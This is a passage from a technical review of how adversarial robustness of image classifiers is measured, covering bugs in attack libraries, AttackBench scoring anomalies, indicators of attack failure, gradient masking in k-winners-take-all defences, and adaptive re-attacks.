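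Scionis and colleagues conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. The early stop shows only that C9's measured curve would still be lower than C6's after 12,000 queries. C6's measured distances are also upper bounds, so a stronger attack might reduce them below C9's. That seems unlikely with a gap of 30 points at 8/255, but when two curves are close, stopping early could reject the more robust model.

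## Audits of attack code and failures that raise no error

Every attack in an ensemble is also a program, and a run can fail by crashing, by finishing without returning an adversarial example, or by returning a valid one that is much farther from the image than necessary.

Cinà and colleagues found crashes in several libraries while building AttackBench. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if the model still classifies any image in the batch correctly after the attack has chosen its starting points. DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails if a label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can use an out-of-range array index.

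A crash wastes time, but it produces no number that an evaluator could mistake for a result. The other two outcomes are silent failures, and AttackBench has an example of each on the model C3 in ℓ∞. Brendel–Bethge, as coded in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), succeeded on 13.7% of the images, but C3 misclassifies 10.1% of them without any attack. AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner succeeded on every image, but its optimality score is 0.6%, compared with 99.0% for the best attack. An evaluator could detect the Brendel–Bethge failure from the success rate, but not the Carlini–Wagner failure.

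Both kinds of silent failure can leave the per-sample minimum larger than it should be.

### How an attack loses an adversarial example it has found

Suppose PGD attacks an image with a budget of 0.5 and takes five steps:

| Step | Size of the change | Difference of logits | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | correct |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 | correct |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.2 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.1 | correct |
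| 5 | 0.50 | 0.3 | correct |

The attack succeeds at step 3, but the region of misclassified points is small and the next step overshoots it. If the code returns the last point, the evaluator receives the point from step 5, which the model classifies correctly. The evaluator then counts the image as robust at a budget of 0.5, although the attack found an adversarial example within that budget.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and TorchAttacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related problem, because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless if the evaluator tests the same model that AutoAttack attacked, but if the evaluator tries the results on a second model, AutoAttack has already discarded changes that might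 have fooled that model.

The same error can do more damage in a minimum-norm attack. DDN deliberately moves back and forth across the decision boundary, so its last point can be on either side. When a fixed-budget attack runs inside a search over budgets, the search counts a lost success as a failure and never tests smaller budgets.

An evaluator can fix this by wrapping the attack in code that checks every point it visits and keeps the best one. Pintor and colleagues keep the misclassified point with the lowest loss, which suits a fixed budget. An evaluator measuring distance should instead keep the misclassified point closest to the original image.

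### Six failures and their indicators

Losing a success is one of six failures that Pintor and colleagues designed automatic tests to detect. Each test, called an indicator, gives a yes-or-no result for one image.

| Failure | When the indicator flags it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: part of the model has no usable derivative | the gradient at the image is zero, or computing it causes an error | replace the derivative of that part with the identity |
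| Stochastic gradients: randomness or noise makes the gradient uninformative | the loss varies by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | average the loss over random versions of the input |
| Implementation error | the last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one is | return the best point |
| Non-converging attack | the lowest loss so far still fell by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 iterations | use more iterations or larger steps |
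| Non-adaptive attack: it ignores part of the defence | the result fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the defended one | include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification: the attack gets stuck, for example in a flat region | the attack fails even without a size limit | change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues class the first two failures in the table, which come from the model and the loss, as loss-landscape failures, and the other four as attack-optimisation failures. They knew of no earlier account of the implementation error or of unreachable misclassification.

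Two of the indicators need a numerical threshold. For stochastic gradients, the test compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁, …, L₁₀₀ at the random points:

V = min( (1/100) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

If L₀ is 1.0 and the other losses differ from it by 0.2 on average, V is 20% and the indicator flags the image. In the calibration data in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, the two defences with noisy gradients had an average V of 41% and 100%, while no other model exceeded about 3%. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have detected both.

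For convergence, the test uses the lowest loss found up to each iteration:

D = (drop in the lowest loss over the last 10 iterations) / (drop over the whole run)

If the loss starts at 1.3 and its lowest value is −0.20 after 90 iterations and −0.23 after 100, D is 0.03/1.53, or about 2%, so the attack needs more iterations or larger steps. In the calibration, D averaged 100% for an attack that took only ten steps, and 17% and 7% for two attacks that did not normalise the gradient. It was below 0.3% for the two sound evaluations.

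The order of the tests saves computation. Pintor and colleagues first check the gradients on 10 images, because attacking the full set is pointless if the gradients are useless. They then run the attack on all images and check for lost successes, poor convergence and results that do not carry over to the defended model. If the attack still fails and no check has flagged a problem, they run it on 10 images with no limit on perturbation size. They warn that a run with no flags can still overestimate robustness.

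### Seven defences before and after the remedies

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, using 100 images for each, so one percentage point is one image. They also ran APGD with its two usual losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The table gives the robust accuracy.

| Defence | Flags in the original evaluation | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After remedies |
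|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | zero gradients, failure without a limit | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy loss, lost successes, poor convergence, failure without a limit | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | noisy loss, lost successes, poor convergence | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | poor convergence, failure without a limit | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
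| Detector based on nearby decisions | poor convergence, failed transfer, failure without a limit | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | failed transfer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | poor convergence, failure without a limit | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original JPEG evaluation ran DeepFool on the network without the compression step, then tested the resulting images on the model with compression. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images barely cross the decision boundary and often fail on a slightly different model. Pintor and colleagues used PGD to push the images further into the wrong class, and approximated the derivative of the compression.

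For the ensemble of networks, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to zero. Most of the other cases needed several remedies at once, so the results do not show how much each one contributed.

The counts for k-winners-take-all allow an estimate of the effect of one error. On 23% of the images, the original attack found an adversarial example along its path but returned a point that failed. Returning the best point in those runs would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 44% without any extra steps. The same subtraction does not work for the random transformations, where the indicator flagged 33% of the images although only 32% had survived the attack. With a random model, a success along the path may be due to luck.

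The remedy for k-winners-take-all also required a lot of computation, because Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points. If the attack draws new points at every step and makes one forward and one backward pass for each, a single step takes 4,000 queries, twice AttackBench's limit for a whole run.

Keeping the better of the two APGD results for each image would have cut accuracy to at most 3% on four of the seven defences. On the other three, the lower of the two accuracies was still 12%, 28% and 51%. Both versions of APGD ignored the noise in two of those defences and the compression in the third, and pooling their results cannot correct that.

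Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators mainly on mistakes that researchers already knew about. They chose six of the defences because others had shown that the evaluations of those defences were wrong. Only deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs, had not been broken before. As controls, they included an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The indicators flagged no problem with either, and PGD reduced the networks' accuracy to 0% and 48%, respectively.

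The main text and appendix also give different ℓ∞ budgets for the distillation result on MNIST, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which would leave any ten-class model about 10% accurate. If the budget was 0.5, the drop from 95% to 1% is therefore much less informative about the model, although it still shows that the original attack had failed.

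Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six published models with no known error in their evaluations. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack still failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For a model by Stutz and colleagues, it failed on all ten images, and accuracy at 8/255 was 90%. AttackBench's results for C3, a model from the same defence, support that conclusion. Its ℓ∞ accuracy curves reach zero by about 0.004, roughly an eighth of 8/255, though the two groups may have used somewhat different versions of the model.

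The warning is less convincing for the other five models. Much larger attack ensembles have since lowered accuracy on leading CIFAR-10 defences by less than one percentage point. An attack that fails even with no limit on perturbation size is flawed, but the flaw may hardly affect its result at 8/255.

### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench saves the best point of each run itself, so lost successes cannot explain the large differences it found between libraries. The next table compares versions of five attacks on C5 in ℓ2. BIM is an older form of PGD that starts at the original image.

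| Attack | Highest-scoring version | Score | Success rate | Lowest-scoring version | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | CleverHans | 95.5% | 99.2% | ART | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| FMN | original, AdvLib | 96.4% | 100% | Foolbox | 48.0% | 100% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks | 94.9% | 100% | AdvLib | 29.4% | 100% |
| APGD | original | 96.0% | 100% | ART | 54.3% | 99.3% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 95.3% | 100% | ART | 23.8% | 99.1% |

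Four of the five low-scoring versions succeeded on at least 99% of the images, so their low scores came from distances that were too large. A paper that reported only success rates would show almost no difference between these four and the best versions.

ART's Carlini–Wagner made 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes per image, while the CleverHans version made 1,000 of each. The ART version therefore completed at most half as many steps within the 2,000-query limit and might do better with a higher one. The CleverHans version is not always the safer choice, because on C2 it succeeded on 76.3% of the images, compared with 99.6% for Foolbox's version.

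For APGD in ℓ1, the original code has an average score of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version has about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced part of this gap to a default setting in ART, which starts the attack from five random points instead of one. Suppose each start takes 200 queries. Within the limit of 2,000 queries, an attack with one start can test ten perturbation budgets, but an attack with five starts can test only two. With five starts, a search that begins at a budget of 10 would test 10 and 5 and then stop, even if an adversarial example exists at a distance of 1.

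Extra restarts usually help an attack, but here they use up the queries it needs to test smaller budgets. They may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison may involve two different algorithms. The 90.9% comes from the APGD variant designed for ℓ1, which AttackBench does not list for ART.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scores 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97.0% in ℓ∞, while the original code scores 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, but they do not isolate the effect of the loss. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the two versions differ by less than three points on four of the five models, so if the loss is responsible, it must matter far more on ImageNet. The published results are also inconsistent, because the table of leading attacks groups the two versions together at 95.9%.

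High-ranking versions most often came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attack's own developers. Two of AttackBench's developers, Rony and Ben Ayed, also wrote AdvLib, but the benchmark does not always favour AdvLib, as the PGD result on C5 shows. Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest on the project page that faulty code may have inflated published robustness results, but they do not estimate how many.

### High scores for attacks that did nothing

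The version of APGD that scored 66.2% on C1 without making a backward pass comes from TorchAttacks. It behaved the same way on every CIFAR-10 model, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and never fooled an image that the model had classified correctly. All ten of its scores should therefore be zero, but AttackBench lists these:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5.2% | 61.0% | 10.1% | 34.5% | 7.6% |
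| Score in ℓ2 | 66.2% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| Score in ℓ∞ | 66.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 56.4% | 63.2% |

On C3 in ℓ2, Foolbox's FMN has the same score of 62.4%, although it succeeded on every image.

The scoring code may draw a straight line where the curve should be flat. If an attack finds nothing, the area under its curve should be the full rectangle ρ·ε0, where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε0 is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If the code instead joins ρ at a budget of zero to an accuracy of zero at ε0, the area is only half as large. Writing φ for the frontier's area as a share of ρ·ε0, the score becomes

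score = (1 − ½) / (1 − φ) = 0.5 / (1 − φ).

This can never be below 50%, and all ten scores are above it. The score of 62.4% would mean that φ is about 20%.

The ℓ∞ results for ART's Brendel–Bethge fit the same explanation. On C2, C4 and C5, it also fooled no additional images, and its scores of 59.2%, 56.4% and 63.2% exactly match those of TorchAttacks' APGD. On C1 and C3, it fooled an extra 5.1% and 3.6% of the images, but its scores are only 0.5% and 0.7%. A few adversarial examples at large distances would produce such low scores, because they would keep the line almost flat up to ε0.

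The size of φ is plausible too. On C5 in ℓ∞, the score of 63.2% implies that φ is about 21%. The plotted curves extend to about 0.25, which would make the frontier's mean distance about 0.05. This is close to the median distances of 0.043 to 0.053 that tuned FMN found on nine CIFAR-10 models.

The straight line is still an inference from published scores and has not been confirmed as a fault in the code. Scoring a dummy attack that returns every image unchanged would test this directly. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, has since reimplemented the framework as a library, so the same test could show whether the problem persists there.

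If the inference is right, scores may also be too high for attacks that fail on only some images. DeepRobust's PGD scores 67.6% in ℓ2 on C5. It fooled the model on 9.5% of images, barely more than the 7.6% that C5 misclassifies without an attack. ART's Carlini–Wagner failed on 38.8% of images for the same model, so its true score may be below 68.8%.

The APGD failure seems to depend on how many images the attack processes together. When Cinà and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ test with one image per batch, they listed TorchAttacks' APGD among the best versions, at 98.5%. The algorithm can therefore work in that library, and the fault probably lies in how the library or the benchmark handles batches.

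### Checks to run before using a distance

An evaluator can catch most of these failures with five checks on a few hundred images:

1. Classify every returned image again with the full defended model. If the label is still correct, record the distance as infinite, not as zero or as the size of the failed change.

2. Recompute the distance from the stored original and the returned image, in the norm that the study reports. Check that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 as well. This catches code that measures a different norm, uses a 0-to-255 scale or returns an invalid image.

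3. Run the attack without a size limit and require a success rate close to 100%. Adversarial examples must exist in this setting, because the attack may turn the image into one from another class. Subtract the images that the model misclassifies anyway, and count the forward and backward passes. A run with no backward passes has not carried out a gradient-based attack.

4. Record the loss and the smallest adversarial distance so far at every step. For a fixed-budget attack, a loss that is still falling at the end calls for more steps. For a minimum-norm attack, the distance is the better guide, because attacks such as DDN and FMN keep returning to the boundary and their loss can level off while the distance is still shrinking.

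5. Run a second implementation on the same images with the same number of queries, and compare the distances image by image. If one version nearly always finds the larger distance, compare the losses, restarts, step sizes and rounding, and repeat a few images with a batch size of one. The smaller valid distance can go into the per-sample minimum even before the evaluator has found the cause.

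## Defences that hide gradients and inflate measured distances

Gradient masking can make a model's gradients useless even to a correctly implemented, well-tuned attack. Some defences mask gradients by accident and others on purpose. A minimum-norm attack on such a model may still succeed on nearly every image, but at distances many times larger than necessary, so the model looks robust and the attack appears to have worked.

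### How masked gradients mislead an attack

A gradient can vanish because the model is very confident. Suppose a two-class model has a difference of logits of 5 at some image, and this margin falls by 10 per unit of ℓ2 distance in the steepest direction, so the boundary is 0.5 away. Multiplying both logits by a constant changes no label and moves no boundary. But the gradient of the cross-entropy equals the predicted probability of the wrong class times the gradient of the margin, and that probability collapses:

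| Factor | Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Length of the cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 after rounding |

Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the last probability and the gradient both round to exactly zero. An attack that uses the difference of logits avoids this problem. The gradient of that difference becomes a hundred times larger but keeps its direction, and DeepFool still estimates the distance correctly, as 500/1,000 = 0.5.

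Suppose an attack falls back on a random direction when the gradient is zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction typically has only about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of its length along the shortest path to the boundary. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the attack has to travel about 28 to cross a boundary 0.5 away. It returns a valid adversarial example, but the measured distance is about 55 times too large.

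Gradients can also be shattered, meaning undefined or wrong because part of the model is discontinuous or numerically unstable. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls by 0.04 for every 0.01 of distance, so that it reaches zero at 0.5. Almost all of the fall happens in sudden jumps, and between jumps the slope is only 0.1. The gradient misses the jumps, so it is also 0.1. DeepFool divides the margin by the gradient, so it moves 20 instead of 0.5. DDN uses only the gradient's direction, which is right here, so it can find the boundary near 0.5. If the margin rose slightly between jumps, the direction would be wrong and DDN would also fail.

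Other defences use fresh random numbers in every forward pass, so the same image has a different gradient each time. These noisy directions make an attack's distances too large, but a recorded distance can also be too small if the model misclassifies an image by chance.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how to attack both kinds of defence, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019). They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many draws. For shattered gradients, they used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the part that shatters the gradient with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the identity function is often a good enough replacement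 if a defence cleans up the image before classifying it.

### A defence designed to destroy gradients

Xiao and colleagues designed their defence to withstand these techniques. It changes only the activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs. Instead of the usual ReLU, the network uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the others to zero. In the main experiments, k was 10% or 20% of the layer's size.

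Suppose a layer produces the values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50) and k is 2. The function keeps 3.00 and 2.01. If the next layer weights the four values by (1, 4, −3, 1), the result is 11.04. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third value to 2.02, the function keeps 3.00 and 2.02 instead, and the result drops to −3.06. The gradient at the original image did not reflect this drop, because the third value had no effect on the result until it displaced the second.

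Xiao and colleagues prove that, for layers with random weights, a smaller change to the image is enough to alter the selection when the layer is wider. They also argue that BPDA would fail because errors in any smooth approximation would accumulate across layers. The network can still learn because its loss varies much more smoothly with the weights than with the image.

The tests of the defence used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, with the new activation function's k set to 10%. MIM is PGD with momentum, and the transfer attack computes its perturbations on a separate network.

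| Network | PGD | MIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, normal training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.9% |
| k-winners-take-all, normal training | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 71.0% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

They took the lowest figure in each row as the network's robustness. By this measure, the new function raised the adversarially trained network's robustness from 43.6% to 50.7%.

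### The re-attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked this defence and 12 others from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, although almost all the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence.

They began by running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the difference of logits along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. The plot showed flat stretches separated by jumps, which explains why a gradient at one point is a poor guide to the model's output even a short distance away.

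Their final attack estimated the slope over a wider area by combining results from 20,000 random perturbations, with a standard deviation of 8/255, at each of its 100 steps. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy from the published 13.1% to zero on the normally trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Under Xiao and colleagues' own attacks, their adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy, so the new function seems to have undone nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

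Tramèr and colleagues say in the text that their estimate uses finite differences, which compare the loss at separate points, but the formula they print averages the gradients at those points. In the staircase example, comparing the margins 0.05 before and after the current point gives a slope of −4, the true trend, while averaging the local slopes gives only −0.1 because it leaves out the jumps. If each perturbation took one or two passes through the model, the attack used 2 to 4 million queries per image, at least 1,000 times AttackBench's limit.

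### AttackBench's results on the same defence

The AttackBench model C4 also uses k-winners-take-all. The next table compares it in ℓ2 with C5, which has ordinary adversarial training. Each row gives the scores of one implementation on both models.

| Attack | Score on C4 | Success on C4 | Score on C5 | Success on C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 83.2% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
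| ALMA (AdvLib) | 37.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 1.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 100% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 0.9% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

These success rates include the 34.5% of images that C4 misclassifies without an attack. Even without those images, FAB succeeded on about 97%.

DeepFool's score of 0.9% means that few of its adversarial examples were close to the original images. Cinà and colleagues plot the frontier for C4 up to a distance of about 10, so the score depends on how far each distance falls below 10. The pool's distances fall below 10 by at most 10 on average, so DeepFool's fall below it by at most 0.09 on average. A distance of 5 or less falls below 10 by at least 5, so at most about 2% of the correctly classified images can have one.

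The staircase example suggests why FAB and DeepFool did so badly. Both divide the margin by the length of the gradient to decide how far to move, so they move much too far when the gradient is much too short. FAB moves back towards the original image after each success, but it repeats the same kind of estimate at the next iteration. DDN and APGD normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine how far they move.

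The benchmark did not test this explanation. FAB may also have had another problem, because many of its runs on C4 must have ended early. It used about 740 queries per image on C4, compared with about 1,980 on C5.

TorchAttacks' version of FAB scores 50.0% on C4, although it fooled almost no additional images. The probable cause is the suspected fault in scoring attacks that found nothing, so on this model an attack with a low score can be more successful than one with a middling score.

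### Is the smallest distance in the pool still too large?

The frontier for C4 extends to about 10 in ℓ2, compared with about 3 for C5. Taken at face value, these distances would mean that C4's most resistant images are more than three times as far from a wrong label as C5's.

When Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked the adversarially trained network, they found adversarial changes of at most 8/255 per value for all but 0.16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. If C4 has the same weakness, almost all of its images have a minimal ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74.

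The range of the plot is inconclusive, however, because a single difficult image can extend it. In the re-attack, 0.16% of 10,000 images would be 16 images, any of which could have a distance of 10. The average distance is more informative. Cinà and colleagues don't report it, but the score of an attack that did nothing allows a rough estimate.

TorchAttacks' APGD found no adversarial examples on C4 in ℓ∞, yet it scores 56.4%. If the scoring code assigned it half the area of the full rectangle, the score implies that the frontier's area is about 11% of the rectangle. The plotted distances extend to about 0.35, so the pool's mean distance would be about 0.04. If all but a few images had adversarial examples within 8/255 (0.031), the true mean minimum distance could not be much above 0.032, and the pool's mean would be at least a fifth too large.

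This estimate assumes that the suspected scoring fault is real and that C4 resembles the networks in the re-attack. C4 classifies 65.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.9% for Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained network with k at 10%, so C4 is a different version of the defence.

AutoAttack's result is stronger evidence that a pool of attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, even when it includes one that doesn't use gradients. On Croce and Hein's k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack's four attacks together left 18.50% accuracy, whereas the re-attack left 0.16% at almost the same budget. The two tests probably used the same network or very similar ones, because Croce and Hein's had a clean accuracy of about 79% and Xiao and colleagues report 78.9%.

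### Signs of masking and their false alarms

Wide disagreement between attacks is one sign of masked gradients, because masking affects each search rule differently. On C5, the scores of APGD, DDN, ALMA and FAB are within 2.8 points of each other, while on C4 they range from 1.2% to 95.8%. Xiao and colleagues' results already showed this pattern on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where the four gradient-based attacks differed by 3.2 points with ReLU and by 19.7 points with k-winners-take-all.

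But their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, show that this sign can mislead. With adversarial training, accuracy under the same four attacks varied more for the ordinary ReLU network (42.7% to 70.3%) than for the k-winners-take-all network (56.9% to 71.5%). DeepFool accounts for most of the ReLU network's spread. Tramèr and colleagues point out that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner minimise the ℓ2 distance, while Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy in ℓ∞, so these attacks should do worse than attacks designed for ℓ∞.

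Faulty code and poor settings can also cause disagreement. An evaluator can check for this by running the same implementations on an undefended model and an adversarially trained one. DeepFool scores only 50.0% on C5, so its weakness on C4 is partly due to the attack itself. Even so, a low score on only one model doesn't prove gradient masking. ALMA also does badly on C3, perhaps only because of its settings.

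Another sign of hidden gradients is that an attack without gradients beats the gradient-based ones. Gradients are extra information, so an attack that uses them well should not do worse than one that has only the model's outputs. On the k-winners-take-all network that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. But a gradient-based attack may also do worse because it had too few steps or a bad loss function, so the evaluator should rule those out first.

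When a transfer attack is the only gradient-free test, its failure to beat gradient-based attacks is weak evidence that a defence isn't hiding gradients. Xiao and colleagues argued that their defence doesn't just hide gradients, because gradient-based attacks always beat transferred ones. Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer attacks are often weak. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer attack therefore can't confirm a claim that a model is, for example, 50% robust.

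Attacks that query the defended model directly are a better test. *Beware the Black-Box* notes that Tramèr and colleagues suggested such an attack on this defence but did not try it.

Gradient masking can also make an attack fail on some images even when the perturbation has no size limit. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for such failures, and Cinà and colleagues measure success without a limit for the same reason. A robustness curve that levels off above zero is also a sign of masking. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the k-winners-take-all evaluation for omitting this curve, which made masking harder to spot.

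This test can also raise a false alarm. On C2 in ℓ2, the original version of FMN succeeded on only 92.1% of images, but DDN succeeded on all of them by following gradients, so FMN's failures don't show that the model's gradients are useless. The test can miss masking too, since DeepFool passes it on C4 with a 100% success rate.

Large gains from restarts suggest a jagged loss, where some starting points work much better than others. However, Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by ten points or more, so a moderate gain is not unusual. Restarts can also help when the gradients are exact, by leading the attack to a nearer wrong class.

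When a model's output is random, the gain from taking the smallest result per image may be due to luck. Tramèr and colleagues studied a generative classifier, which learns how images of each class arise. This one also used random sampling, and it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. When they tried a few thousand random perturbations per image, its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. Classifying each perturbed image many times shows which attacks succeeded only by luck.

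The most direct test changes only the gradient and keeps the same model, images and search rule. If smoothing the gradient greatly reduces the measured distance, the original gradients were misleading. The test takes a lot of computation, and too little smoothing can miss the problem. When Pintor and colleagues smoothed over 2,000 random points, a k-winners-take-all model still had 9% accuracy under attack. Accuracy was far lower when Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points, though the models may differ.

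Changing the loss takes less compute but is a less specific test for gradient masking, because a large improvement can mean either that the old loss was saturated or that it suited the attack poorly. In the first HO-FMN experiments, FMN did far worse with cross-entropy than with the difference of logits. AutoAttack had no such difficulty with the same models, so the poor results came from combining cross-entropy with FMN and are not evidence that the defences masked gradients.

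### Why agreement can mislead

Attacks can give similar results because they all fail in the same way. On C4 in ℓ2, the best versions of PDGD, FMN, PDPGD, DDN and BIM score 84.0%, 83.7%, 83.5%, 83.2% and 82.2%. An evaluator who ran only these five attacks would find very similar average distances and might conclude that they were close to the minimum. APGD scores 95.8%, which shows that much smaller distances were possible on many images.

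APGD also follows gradients, so its distances may be too large as well. The optimality score can't reveal an error that every attack in the pool shares.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of gradient-based attacks does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. They add that taking the per-sample minimum requires only a distance for each image, so evaluators could include attacks that do not use gradients.

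### Adding decision-based and adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label, can match a gradient-based attack if it runs to convergence. That can take many queries, and a run that stops early gives a loose bound. Comparing the computation used by the two kinds of attack also requires care, because a decision-based attack makes only forward passes. Scionis and colleagues note that adding such attacks would require a more general unit than their count of forward and backward passes.

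Suppose ten gradient-based attacks all find a distance of 2.0 on an image and a decision-based attack finds 0.8. The per-sample minimum drops to 0.8, regardless of the agreement among the other ten. If the decision-based attack finds 2.5 instead, the minimum stays at 2.0. That is somewhat better evidence that 2.0 is close to the true minimum than the same result from an eleventh gradient-based attack, but the decision-based attack may have stopped at a local minimum or run out of queries.

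An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence. Its search may use a smoothed gradient, a BPDA replacement or a new loss. The result is still valid as long as the complete defended model misclassifies the final image.

Sometimes the goal of the search has to change as well. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that adds noise to each image and rejects it if its logits change suspiciously. Carlini–Wagner stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the label, so the defence can detect its results. PGD pushes the image so far into the wrong class that the model's confidence becomes unusually high, which the defence can also detect. The defence's developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

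Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same logits as that one. The defence detected 17% of the resulting images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the defence detected none, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. Against such a defence, an adversarial example counts only if the detector accepts it. A pool of ordinary minimum-norm attacks could therefore fail almost completely, because they all produce points just past the boundary.

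Tramèr and colleagues report that no single strategy would have been enough for all 13 defences, and conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They used only known techniques, though, and most of their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Most of the time goes into studying the defence and finding out which part makes the standard attacks fail.
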